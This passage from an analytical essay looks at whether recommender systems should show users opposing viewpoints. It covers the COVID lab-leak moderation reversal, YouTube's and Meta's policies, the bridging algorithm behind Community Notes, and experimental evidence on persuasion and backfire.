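|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | Settled | Settled | Belief in it is deviant | No space in general articles |
| Are humans warming the climate? | Settled | Settled | Long treated as controversial, now mostly consensus | Little or no space for denial |
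| Should governments tax carbon? | Partly agreed | Open | Legitimate controversy | Space for several positions |
| Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory? (early 2021) | Seemed settled, but without a proper count | Open | Mostly treated as deviant | Little space |

The shape of the Earth is the easiest case. A company loses almost nothing by refusing to recommend flat-Earth videos as counterpoints, since people who want to study flat-Earth arguments can search for them.

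Experts can agree on part of a policy question without settling the whole. In Koehler's data, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules. But whether to have one also depends on how much people today should give up for future generations and whether poor households should get compensation, and economists have no special authority on either. One of the panel's dissenters on taxi prices similarly objected that efficiency isn't the same as welfare. A company that treated the economists' answer as settling whether to have a carbon tax would hide a disagreement about values.

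People sometimes disagree about whether a question is open as well as about its answer. Xin calls these questions "tipping issues", a term from the educator Diana Hess, and discusses the example of whether trans women are women. Some activists compare their opponents to flat-earthers, while some academics say that the question is unsettled and that refusing to debate it threatens academic freedom. Xin doesn't take a side, and argues that knowing whether a question is settled isn't enough to decide whether to debate it. Debating an open question can silence people if one side's claims add to the stigma they face, and refusing to debate a settled one can make the public distrust the experts. A company can't avoid taking a position on tipping issues, because choosing whether to include the other side means treating the question as either open or closed.

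The clearest case of a large platform wrongly treating a question as settled is the origin of COVID-19. In February 2021 Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made or manufactured to the list of false claims it would remove. In late May it said it would no longer remove the claim, citing ongoing investigations and consultation with public health experts. No decisive evidence had appeared in the meantime, but scientists had published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident, and President Joe Biden had ordered a review by the US intelligence agencies.

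Facebook seems to have mistaken the statements of prominent experts for the view of experts in general. In February 2020, 27 scientists had signed a letter in *The Lancet* condemning theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. One of the letter's organizers led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory under suspicion. The wording of Facebook's rule added to the confusion. "Man-made" could describe a deliberately built weapon or a virus altered in an ordinary experiment, and users could easily confuse either with a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory. Experts had much better grounds for rejecting the weapon theory than for rejecting the escape of a natural virus.

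The reversal doesn't show that the virus came from a laboratory. In 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. An expert group advising the World Health Organization said the available evidence favored a natural spillover from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without more data from China. The epistemic criterion gives the right answer in the table, but it's easy to apply in hindsight. In early 2021 many well-informed people sincerely thought the laboratory theory was unreasonable.

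### Two ways to be wrong

A company can treat an open question as settled, as Facebook did, or treat a settled question as open. The first error hides a view that may be true and gives people a reason to distrust the company's later, correct decisions. It's also hard to detect, because the company has silenced the people most likely to point it out.

The long controversy over vaccines and autism shows the harm the second error can do. It began with a fraudulent 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal took nearly 12 years to retract. In *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, Sander van der Linden and colleagues argue that the media's habit of presenting both sides spread the claim and confused the public. Parents who believe it may leave their children unprotected against measles. Governments can make this error too. In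 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines*, published in The Microbiologist, reports that messages stressing uncertainty about vaccines made people see them as riskier, lowered their intention to get vaccinated and reduced their trust in the CDC.

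How sure a company should be before it hides a view depends on which error is worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the view is wrong, $S$ the cost of showing a wrong view and $H$ the cost of hiding a right one. Hiding the view has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{H}{S+H}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the company should hide any view that is more likely wrong than right. If hiding a right view is nine times as bad, it should be at least 90% sure, and if it's 99 times as bad, 99% sure. A company that hid a hundred views, each 97% likely to be wrong, should expect to have hidden about three that were right. (The share of experts who reject a view isn't the same as $p$. If 97% of them reject it for independent reasons, the view may be almost certainly wrong.)

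The harm of hiding a view also depends on how the company hides it. When Facebook removed posts, users could no longer find the claim there or argue about it. A recommender that merely declines to pick an item as a counterpoint leaves it available to anyone who searches for it or follows its author. That makes $H$ much smaller, so the company can reasonably act on less certainty. The second horn is therefore a stronger objection to deleting posts than to choosing counterpoints selectively.

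### What YouTube and Meta have done

YouTube has used the milder method for years. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, a flat Earth and false claims about the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing. Up to nine people rated each sample video using published guidelines, and qualified experts judged some subjects. YouTube used their judgments to train software that assessed the rest. It also gave more prominence to news outlets and health organizations that it considered authoritative.

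YouTube said that by December 2019, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company chose both the definition of "borderline" and the measure, so this is weak evidence that its judgments were correct. It does show that a platform can make such judgments on a large scale without deleting anything.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, relied more on outside fact-checkers. From late 2016 they rated individual claims, and Facebook showed posts they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end this program in the United States and replace it with notes written and rated by users. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and said it would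 resume recommending more political content.

YouTube also loosened its rules. In 2023 it stopped removing false claims of fraud in past US presidential elections, and in December 2024 it ended its separate COVID-19 rules. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that creators could seek to return if YouTube had terminated their channels for repeatedly breaking rules that no longer applied. Alphabet also said that YouTube would not give fact-checkers the power to label or act on videos.

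Both companies continued to decide which questions were settled. Meta's change initially applied only to the United States, and YouTube kept broader rules on medical misinformation. The version of those rules announced in 2023 allowed YouTube to remove certain health claims that contradicted either local health authorities or the WHO. A company that defers to official bodies doesn't have to judge the science itself, but this works only while those bodies agree. After the CDC changed its website, an American video stating flatly that vaccines don't cause autism contradicted the CDC, even though claiming that they do contradicted the WHO.

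## Is there a way between the two horns?

Opponents of counterpoints can combine the two problems into one argument:

1. A recommender that shows counterpoints either filters them or doesn't.
2. If it doesn't filter them, people will see fringe material.
3. If it does filter them, someone has to judge which questions are settled.
4. Showing people fringe material is unacceptable.
5. Letting someone judge which questions are settled is unacceptable.
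6. Therefore, recommenders shouldn't show counterpoints.

The conclusion follows only if "filter" means the same thing throughout. The word could mean two things here, and each makes one of the premises doubtful. If it means any rule for leaving items out, a filter need not involve settled questions, since a company could leave out only posts that contain insults. If it means leaving out items that contradict a settled answer, a list with the insults removed still counts as unfiltered, and so does a list of items that people on both sides liked. Lists like these might contain very little fringe material.

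The premises about what is unacceptable treat matters of degree as absolute. One fringe item in a thousand is much less of a problem than one in ten. Declining to recommend flat-Earth videos is a much smaller use of power than deleting posts about the origin of a virus.

The argument also applies to ordinary ranking. If we replace "counterpoints" with "posts", the premises are about as plausible as before, and the conclusion is that recommenders shouldn't show posts. Ordinary feeds already contain some material from untrustworthy sources, and YouTube already judges which videos are "borderline". Opponents can reply that counterpoints make things worse, because the company picks items users didn't ask for and may lend them credibility by labelling them "another viewpoint". That is a good reply, but the question then becomes how much fringe material or judgment a particular design would add,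 and whether the benefits are worth it.

### Four things a filter can judge

A filter can screen items for accuracy, civil tone, reliable sourcing or appeal to a broad range of people. Each kind of filter makes different mistakes.

| What the filter judges | A false item it might let through | A true item it might block |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A mistake that most experts share | A discovery that most experts still reject |
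| Tone | A courteous essay claiming that vaccines cause autism | A furious post about a real cover-up |
| Reliability of the source | An error in a respected newspaper | A scoop by an unknown blogger |
| Breadth of appeal | The claim that the King owns every swan in Britain | An article on climate science, where one party's voters reject it |

Only the filter for correctness requires someone to decide which view is correct. A filter for reliable sources nearly does too, because people usually judge a source by whether its past claims were true. Most proposed ways out of the dilemma filter for tone or breadth of appeal, because those filters can work without anyone deciding what is true. A few proposals go further and don't use the content at all.

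### Balancing without reading

Li, Kang and De Bie (2024), in *Content-Agnostic Moderation for Stance-Neutral Recommendations*, studied software that rebalances recommendations using only records of who saw and clicked on what. They proved that no such method can guarantee a chosen mix of stances. Suppose a user on each of two platforms gets four videos about a carbon tax, and the click records are identical. On the first platform all four videos support the tax, while on the second two support it and two oppose it. To balance the stances, the software should replace two videos on the first platform and none on the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases from the records.

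The method can still work if clicks reveal people's stances. If supporters and opponents of the tax watch different videos, the software can mix the two sets without knowing what either is about. It can also work if the pool has equal numbers of items for each stance, because giving every item the same exposure then balances the stances. In simulations, methods that broke up clusters of like-minded users and items made recommendations more balanced and kept clicks at a satisfactory level.

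However, this kind of balancing does not protect viewers from fringe material. Equal exposure would give a fringe creator's video as many viewers as a national broadcaster's. Someone also has to choose the target, and equal shares for each stance would create false balance on a settled question. The method avoids judging content, but it does so by accepting the first horn of the dilemma.

Adding randomness has the same weakness. In *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment at the University of Rochester with 163 people. Participants rated five statements about spending money on climate change, each on a seven-point scale. After rating each statement, they read three other people's answers and could change their rating. They also chose three people to follow. For 82 participants, the software recommended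 people with similar views and showed the answers of those they followed. For the other 81, it recommended people at random, and after the opening round two of the three answers they read came from people they hadn't chosen.

Participants changed their ratings 27.4% of the time in the random group and 22.9% in the similar group, a difference that could be due to chance. Those in the random group followed people whose views differed from their own by an average of 1.55 points, compared with 1.20 in the similar group. But the software had offered the random group people with more distant views, and participants still tended to choose the closer ones.

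In the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, Proma says that when algorithms add randomness, users "become more open to differing views". The results only weakly support this. The experiment also can't show how randomness would affect exposure to fringe material, because everyone read answers from other paid participants. A random selection from all of YouTube would include whatever people post there, unless someone first decided which videos were eligible.

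### Adding civility

Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, proposed in 2021 that platforms combine diversity with civility, for example by choosing polite counterpoints to the user's view. Since Twitter's algorithm favored anger more strongly than extreme positions, a civility filter would counteract the larger effect.

Someone still has to judge what counts as uncivil. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes a framework that lists signs of polarization software could look for, including the plural "you" and "they" in reply threads. A filter based on these signs might flag a parent who writes "they closed our school." People with a serious grievance often sound angry, so a strict filter would hide them more often than people who are content with how things are. Agonistic theorists would particularly object to that. A civility filter also wouldn't catch politely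 worded falsehoods.

Stray has also proposed measuring how people feel instead of how posts sound. A platform would occasionally ask users to rate how warmly they feel towards each of the two parties, then check which recently shown items tended to come before a smaller gap between the ratings. This avoids a list of forbidden words, but the company would have to assume that warmer feelings towards the other party are always an improvement, which might not be true if that party had just tried to overturn an election.

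### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking orders items by how much approval they get from people who usually disagree, so the people running it don't have to decide whether an item is true. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that its purpose is mutual understanding, not shared beliefs. YourView, an Australian site that ran before the country's 2013 election, used a version of it. Participants gained credibility when their comments on an issue won support from people who disagreed with them about it.

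Ovadya and Thorburn, two leading advocates of bridging, are much less confident about simply showing people more posts from sources they don't normally see. They cite research suggesting that doing so indiscriminately can make relations between the groups worse. They therefore share some of the opponents' doubts about unfiltered counterpoints.

The largest working example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly under a post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system, which is open to contributors in the United States and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries.

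Twitter started the program in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a large group from one side could satisfy on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$:

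$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ is the rater's own term, which is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating, which accounts for people's tendency to like notes from their own side. The note's own term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness left over after accounting for the other terms.

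The system works in four steps:

1. It removes notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes.
2. It finds the values that best predict the remaining ratings. Nobody tells it who is on the left or right. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar factors.
3. It removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then fits the model again.
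4. It shows notes whose own term is at least 0.40.

The fitting also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for a note's own term as for its factor. When partisanship and quality could both explain why people liked a note, the model therefore favors partisanship as the explanation. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one.

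### A worked example

Suppose three notes have 20 ratings each, 17 from raters with a factor of +1 and three from raters with a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the baseline be 0.5 and the rater terms 0, and ignore the penalties. Each note's own term is then the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.5, and its factor is half the difference between those rates.

| Note | Helpful, raters at +1 | Helpful, raters at −1 | Overall approval | Own term | Factor |
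|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a senator's motives | 17 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 85% | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Shows that a photo is from another year | 14 of 17 | 3 of 3 | 85% | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Cites studies showing that a vaccine is safe | 17 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 90% | 0.17 | +0.33 |

All three notes would have passed the old 84% rule. Only the photo note passes under bridging, although the vaccine note has higher overall approval. The three raters at −1 have as much influence as the 17 at +1, so one camp can't get a note shown just by having more members.

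*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still gives the threshold as 0.40, though X now runs several versions of the model and applies further tests. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), one of these tests requires a note's factor to be less than 0.5 from zero. The note mocking the senator would also fail that test.

Outsiders can check this system much more easily than they can check X's feed. In *Request a Note* (2025), a reconstruction of the published algorithm matched 99.7% of X's decisions about notes.

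There is some evidence that bridging picks better notes than the 84% rule did. In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw notes picked by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes picked by the 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen algorithm's effect look larger than it is. In a later survey, which also included notes with somewhat lower scores, the reduction for bridging was 26%.

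### Who decides which divides count

Meta and X decide who may rate notes, which raters to ignore and how high the threshold is, although Meta states on its page that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written". Less obviously, they also decide how many kinds of disagreement the model can represent.

Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a version of the model to 212.9 million ratings from June 2026, giving each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The main line seemed to represent left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, based on which topics divided people along it, though part of the pattern may reflect regional or language differences. Adding the second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third hardly helped.

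Both divides can affect the same subject. A note that cites a health agency on COVID-19 vaccines may need approval from the left and the right, and from people who trust the agency as well as people who don't. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that split people least along the other divide, but only 11.7% of those that split them most.

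Adding a line to the model wouldn't get these notes shown under the current rule, because their own terms were low in both versions. Some may have been less helpful. X could require agreement across both divides, which would hide more notes, or across either one, which would show more. The ratings can show that a divide exists, but someone still has to decide whether a note must win agreement across it.

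### True claims that divide people

The most serious objection is that bridging hides true claims that one side dislikes. Notes about scams do well because nearly everyone dislikes scams. In the 2026 data, X had shown 10.85% of all notes. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 8.7% for climate, 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, one of the system's designers, describes COVID-19 as a good test because people who normally disagree had to find the notes helpful, but the 2026 share for COVID-19 and vaccines was slightly below the average for all notes.

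In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found the same pattern around four elections when they compared election notes with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
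| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

They argue that this follows from the design, because a system that requires agreement will rarely act where people disagree most. However, a low rate doesn't prove that X is hiding good notes, since partisans may also write worse notes during elections. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites more direct evidence from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation had failed to get enough agreement to appear. The group itself judged which notes were accurate, but even a much lower figure would be a serious failing in a fact-checking system.

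Bridging would have had mixed success with the hard cases discussed earlier. It would keep out flat-Earth videos without expert review, because few people on either side like them. In a country where one party's voters accept climate science, it would probably reject essays that call climate change a hoax, but it might also reject plain accounts of the science. In early 2021, opinion on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory had split along party lines, so bridging would probably have held the theory back, as Facebook did.

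Supporters can reply that the harm depends on what bridging is used to choose. A misleading post stays up uncorrected if X withholds an accurate note, but a user just sees a different post if a recommender passes over a divisive counterpoint. The objection is therefore much stronger against using bridging as the only check on false claims than against using it to choose counterpoints.

Another reply is that people may adapt, so more true claims win approval over time. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch to bridging in February 2022. Raters and notes became less concentrated in two opposing camps. The model reached a decision on a growing share of notes, though still a smaller share than the old rule did. Raters also became harsher, and the share of negative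 interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but negative interactions followed party lines less closely. Independent evaluators scored notes from after the switch higher, but they scored only 160 notes, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Pressure on the smaller camp

Alimohammadi and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar drift towards the center. In September 2022 Twitter began scoring raters on whether they agreed with a note's eventual result, and new contributors needed a high enough score to write notes. Over the following months, the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues think people in the smaller camp had learned to vote for the result they expected.

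The same data could show raters becoming fairer or learning to conform, because a rater who has grown more open-minded and one who guesses the result both move towards the center. Neither study had a randomized comparison, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may have changed who took part. Raters who joined before the scoring began shifted more than newer ones, which gives some support to the idea that the rule itself had an effect.

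If conformity is the problem, X could fix it without giving up bridging. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model adjusts for their viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the result. Raters who reliably dissented would keep their influence. In tests on past ratings, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the existing one.

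Bridging protects a camp of 15% much better than majority voting does, as the worked example shows, but only if the camp lies at one end of a divide that the model represents. It doesn't help a view that only a few people on each side hold. A proposal to let voters choose the monarch from the royal family might have the support of 2% of monarchists and 2% of republicans, and it would fail for the same reason as a flat-Earth video. A critical theorist, who wants the largest shares to go to rarely heard opinions, would therefore reject bridging as a way to choose counterpoints.

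### From notes to counterpoints

Notes and counterpoints have different purposes, so a company couldn't just apply the formula for notes to a feed. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that ranking by diverse approval may favor shallow material such as cat memes. A feed of such material would avoid extremism but wouldn't show anyone an opposing view. They also ask whether platforms have enough serious posts that win approval from both sides.

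A quota would solve the problem with the cats if the recommender filled the reserved place with the opposing item that has the highest own term. A supporter of a carbon tax might see a conservative's argument that the tax would hurt rural drivers, because other supporters of the tax had found it fair. The company wouldn't need to judge whether the argument was correct, but it would need to know which side each item took, and the methods for labelling stances make many mistakes.

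Time is another difficulty. In early 2025, half of the notes that X eventually showed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post, while posts on X get about half of their reposts within roughly six hours. A feed couldn't wait for enough people on both sides to rate a new post, so it would have to predict their approval from earlier posts. The prediction would be least reliable for new subjects, where people haven't yet taken sides. Small language communities would have similar trouble. Notes in Greek typically get 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes overall.

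This design would avoid most fringe material and need far fewer judgments about settled questions than a filter for correctness. But a false claim that both sides like would pass, so a company that cared about accuracy would still need a short list of exceptions. Opponents who find any such list unacceptable would still object, but they would have to object to YouTube's existing recommendations for the same reason.

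## Do people move towards opposing views or away from them?

Requiring approval from both sides might keep extreme counterpoints out of people's feeds. But showing the remaining counterpoints would be of little use if reading them changed nothing, and harmful if it pushed people further apart. Researchers have tested how people respond by having thousands of them read, watch or talk to the other side.

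### Three ways opinions can move

Persuasion is a shift towards the position a message argues for, and backfire is a shift away from it. Both are relative to what people would have thought without the message, so researchers compare people who saw it with a control group that didn't. If everyone became more conservative during a month of bad news about crime, a conservative who spent that month reading liberal posts may have moved right without any backfire.

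Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people on both sides of an issue usually move in the same direction by about the same amount, so they stay about as far apart as before. For example, an argument for immigration would slightly raise support among both those who already favored it and those who opposed it.

Counterpoints could still bring the two sides closer, because each side would be reading different articles. If liberals average −0.50 on some question and conservatives +0.50, and each side reads an article that moves it 0.05 towards the other, the gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.90.

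| What people read, and how they react | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | +0.50 | 1.00 |
| Everyone reads a conservative article and finds it persuasive | −0.45 | +0.55 | 1.00 |
| Each side reads the other's article and finds it persuasive | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0.90 |
| Each side reads the other's article and it backfires | −0.55 | +0.55 | 1.10 |

Averages can hide backfire. If 60 people move half a point towards a message and 40 move half a point away, the average is a shift of 0.1 towards it. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that nobody can observe the same person's opinion both with and without a message, so an experiment can show that backfire happened but can't show that it happened to nobody. Researchers can look for hidden backfire by checking whether opinions became more spread out, but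 this would also happen if a message persuaded some people more than others.

### Why backfire seemed likely

According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people want to be right, but they also want to reach particular conclusions. When the second desire is stronger, they find evidence for their own side more convincing and work hard to think of objections to opposing evidence. Someone who reads an opposing article could therefore finish it with more objections than before and hold their original view more firmly.

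In a classic 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed. But every student saw this evidence, so there was no comparison group, and people may misjudge how much their own views have changed.

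The prediction of backfire fails if people who see evidence against their view move towards that evidence. Coppock says only that backfire is rare, so refuting him would require showing that messages often persuade one group and repel another. Motivated reasoning as a whole is harder to refute because, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge, the theories that allow for backfire also allow for its absence. The experiments can show how common backfire is, but not whether people reason their way to conclusions they like.

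### Arguments and facts

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments on issues where they thought backfire was likely. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, they showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study of gun control. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favored them and 3 points among people who hadn't, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Views on specific gun policies hardly changed.

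In the second experiment, about 1,170 people recruited online watched two short videos about the minimum wage. The table shows how far the videos moved people's preferred hourly minimum, compared with watching one video from each side.

| Videos | People who had wanted a low minimum | People in between | People who had wanted a high minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for a higher minimum | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
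| Two against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |

Every group moved in the direction of the videos, although the 60-cent rise is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The groups moved by different amounts, so "parallel" is only roughly right.

The third experiment repeated the death penalty study with about 680 people and a better design, in which different groups saw different combinations of evidence. People who saw two reports that the death penalty reduces crime believed more strongly in its deterrent effect than people who saw two reports that it increases crime. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty itself differed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

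Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight later corrections, none of which changes a conclusion.

Corrections of false claims have a similar history. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could backfire. Wood and Porter then ran 36 versions of the test on a range of issues and found backfire in only one. In a later book, they tested more than fifty corrections and found none that backfired. However, Nyhan and other researchers found that correcting a myth about vaccines lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already wary of vaccines, and a second experiment had the same result.

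Most of these effects are small and fade. In one of Coppock's examples, people read a newspaper article by Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. Among 860 people recruited online, support for the tax rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Ten days later, 80% of the increase remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. This is more than usual, as Coppock estimates that only a third to a half of a typical effect remains after ten days.

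Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments, but not information about which groups support a position, which he calls group cues. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. A post in a feed often combines an argument with a group cue, because users can see who wrote it. A conservative who reads a well-known Democrat's good argument for a carbon tax might respond to the argument, the name or both.

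### Experiments with real media

Reading one article because a researcher asked you to is very different from seeing opposing views every day for weeks. Five field experiments come closer to this daily exposure. The table gives the number of people in the main analysis, or in the whole experiment for the CNN and Turkish studies.

| What people received | People | Length | Political opinions | Feelings towards the other side |
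|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets from the other side | 1,239 | 1 month | Republicans moved away, no clear change among Democrats | Not reported |
| Facebook posts from the other side's news outlets | 17,635 | 2 months | No clear change | Slightly less hostile |
| Articles from the other side's most extreme sites | 784 | 12 days | Almost no change | No clear change |
| CNN instead of Fox News | About 800 | 1 month | Moved towards CNN's coverage, then faded | No clear change |
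| News from the other side in Türkiye | 4,720 | 7 months | Moved towards it | Less hostile at first, then no change |

The best-known evidence for backfire is the retweet experiment in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017, the researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side. People could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

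Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 SD. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal than other Democrats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two shifts is only borderline significant on these figures, so the experiment is weak evidence that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to move away from opposing views.

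The much larger effect often reported for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly, 0.60 points, is probably too high. It comes mostly from dividing the 0.12 by the share of Republicans who did so well, which assumes that the bot had no effect on the others. But a Republican who got one answer wrong had probably still read plenty of liberal tweets. For the same reason, the rise in the estimates from less attentive to more attentive groups isn't separate evidence that more exposure caused more backfire.

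In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2020), the economist Ro'ee Levy ran an experiment that came much closer to how a platform might work. In early 2018 he invited American Facebook users to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and Slate, or up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the National Review. He didn't pay them to subscribe, and about half accepted. Facebook's algorithm then selected which of the outlets' posts they saw, and it showed fewer from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones.

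Two months later, people offered opposing outlets had slightly less affective polarization than people offered like-minded ones, by 0.03 SD. Among those who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.06 SD, and their gap between the two parties on the feeling thermometer was about 1 degree smaller. By comparison, the average American's gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey samples are included. Participants' political opinions didn't measurably change.

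The drop in hostility is tiny, but it took only a single click to produce. Some of the apparent drop could in principle come from like-minded outlets making people more hostile. Comparisons with the control group suggest that the opposing outlets were responsible, but these comparisons are less reliable because people in the control group were more likely to finish the study.

Another team tried to create the conditions most likely to cause backfire. They asked liberals to read a political article on Breitbart, The Blaze or The American Spectator every other day for twelve days, and conservatives to do the same with Mother Jones, Democracy Now or The Nation. Participants pasted in each article's address and wrote a short reaction. Of the 639 people assigned to do this, 505 completed the final survey, as did 279 of the 319 in a control group.

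The readers didn't become more hostile to the other party or more extreme in their views on the economy, climate change, immigration, gun policy or Donald Trump. Those who completed most of the readings became more moderate on guns. On a few issues, readers became slightly more negative about people who disagreed with them, but these differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Fewer than one in ten reactions to the articles used uncivil language, and readers rated the sites' positions as fairly moderate.

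This is good evidence against large backfire effects, even from outlets far from the reader's own position. But with 784 people, the experiment could easily have missed a shift as small as the 0.11 SD found among Bail's Republicans.

### Why did Republicans on Twitter move away?

The result could be due to chance, but that isn't very likely, since a difference as large as the one among Republicans would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Bail and colleagues had also predicted that backfire would be more likely among conservatives. But they say they couldn't identify what caused it, and several possible explanations would have different implications for feeds.

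The most important caveat is that the liberal bot shared tweets only from prominent people. It chose messages at random from across the liberal spectrum, but prominent people in politics are more polarized than the public. Some Republicans may have reacted against elites as such. A tweet from a Democratic senator is also a strong reminder of party identity and has little room for an argument. If the choice of sources explains the reaction, the same Republicans might have responded quite differently to a thoughtful post by a liberal neighbor.

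Republicans may also have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. The control group didn't get 24 extra tweets a day from their own side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of opposing views from the effect of more political content. A company could avoid this problem by replacing some of a user's political posts with counterpoints instead of adding to them. Bail and colleagues also couldn't rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more messages from women and members of racial and ethnic minorities, which the liberal bot retweeted.

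Bail and colleagues ran additional analyses, which suggest that the shift didn't come from people knowing they were in a study, or from the liberal bot's messages being more extreme than the conservative bot's. Extreme messages could still have contributed to the shift, since both bots could have been too extreme for their readers.

The other experiments make the explanations about prominent sources and group cues more plausible. Levy's participants got news posts from outlets they had chosen to follow, and the readers of extreme sites chose their own articles. Neither group showed the backfire that Bail found. But the experiments also differed in platform, payment, length and what they measured, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The bot experiment is reasonable evidence that seeing many tweets from the other side's elites can backfire among some people, but it gives little support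 to the claim that opposing views generally backfire.

### Watching the other channel

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much heavier exposure to opposing views. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers in late 2020, 92% of whom identified as Republicans. They assigned more than 300 of them to watch CNN instead, paid them $15 an hour and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen. According to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the two researchers attribute the results partly to "partisan coverage filtering", in which networks report information selectively depending on whether it helps their side.

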